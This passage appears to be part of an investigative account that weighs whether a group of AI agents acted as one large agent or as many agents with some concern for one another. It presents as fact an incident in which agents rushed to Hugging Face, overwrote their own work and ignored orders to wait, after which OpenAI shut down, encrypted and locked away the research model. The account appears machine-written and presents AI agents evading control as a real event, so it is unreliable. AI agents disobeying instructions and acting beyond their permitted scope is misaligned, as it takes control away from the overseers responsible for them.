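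The simpler assumption that each agent wanted to pass its own task also predicts the rush to Hugging Face. It explains the volunteers less well, unless we add that each agent cared a little about the others. With that addition, it also predicts that agents would back out when the harm to themselves was too great, which the single-agent description gets wrong. A single agent would also have no reason to overwrite its own work or ignore its own orders to wait. The record therefore fits a description of many similar agents with a shared problem and some concern for one another better than it fits a description of one large agent.

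This comparison relies on what the agents did, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires changing the agents' circumstances and seeing which description still works. For instance, one could give half the agents solvable tasks and see whether they kept helping the rest. Cotra said the investigators could not run such experiments because OpenAI had shut down the research model. OpenAI told them it had also encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.
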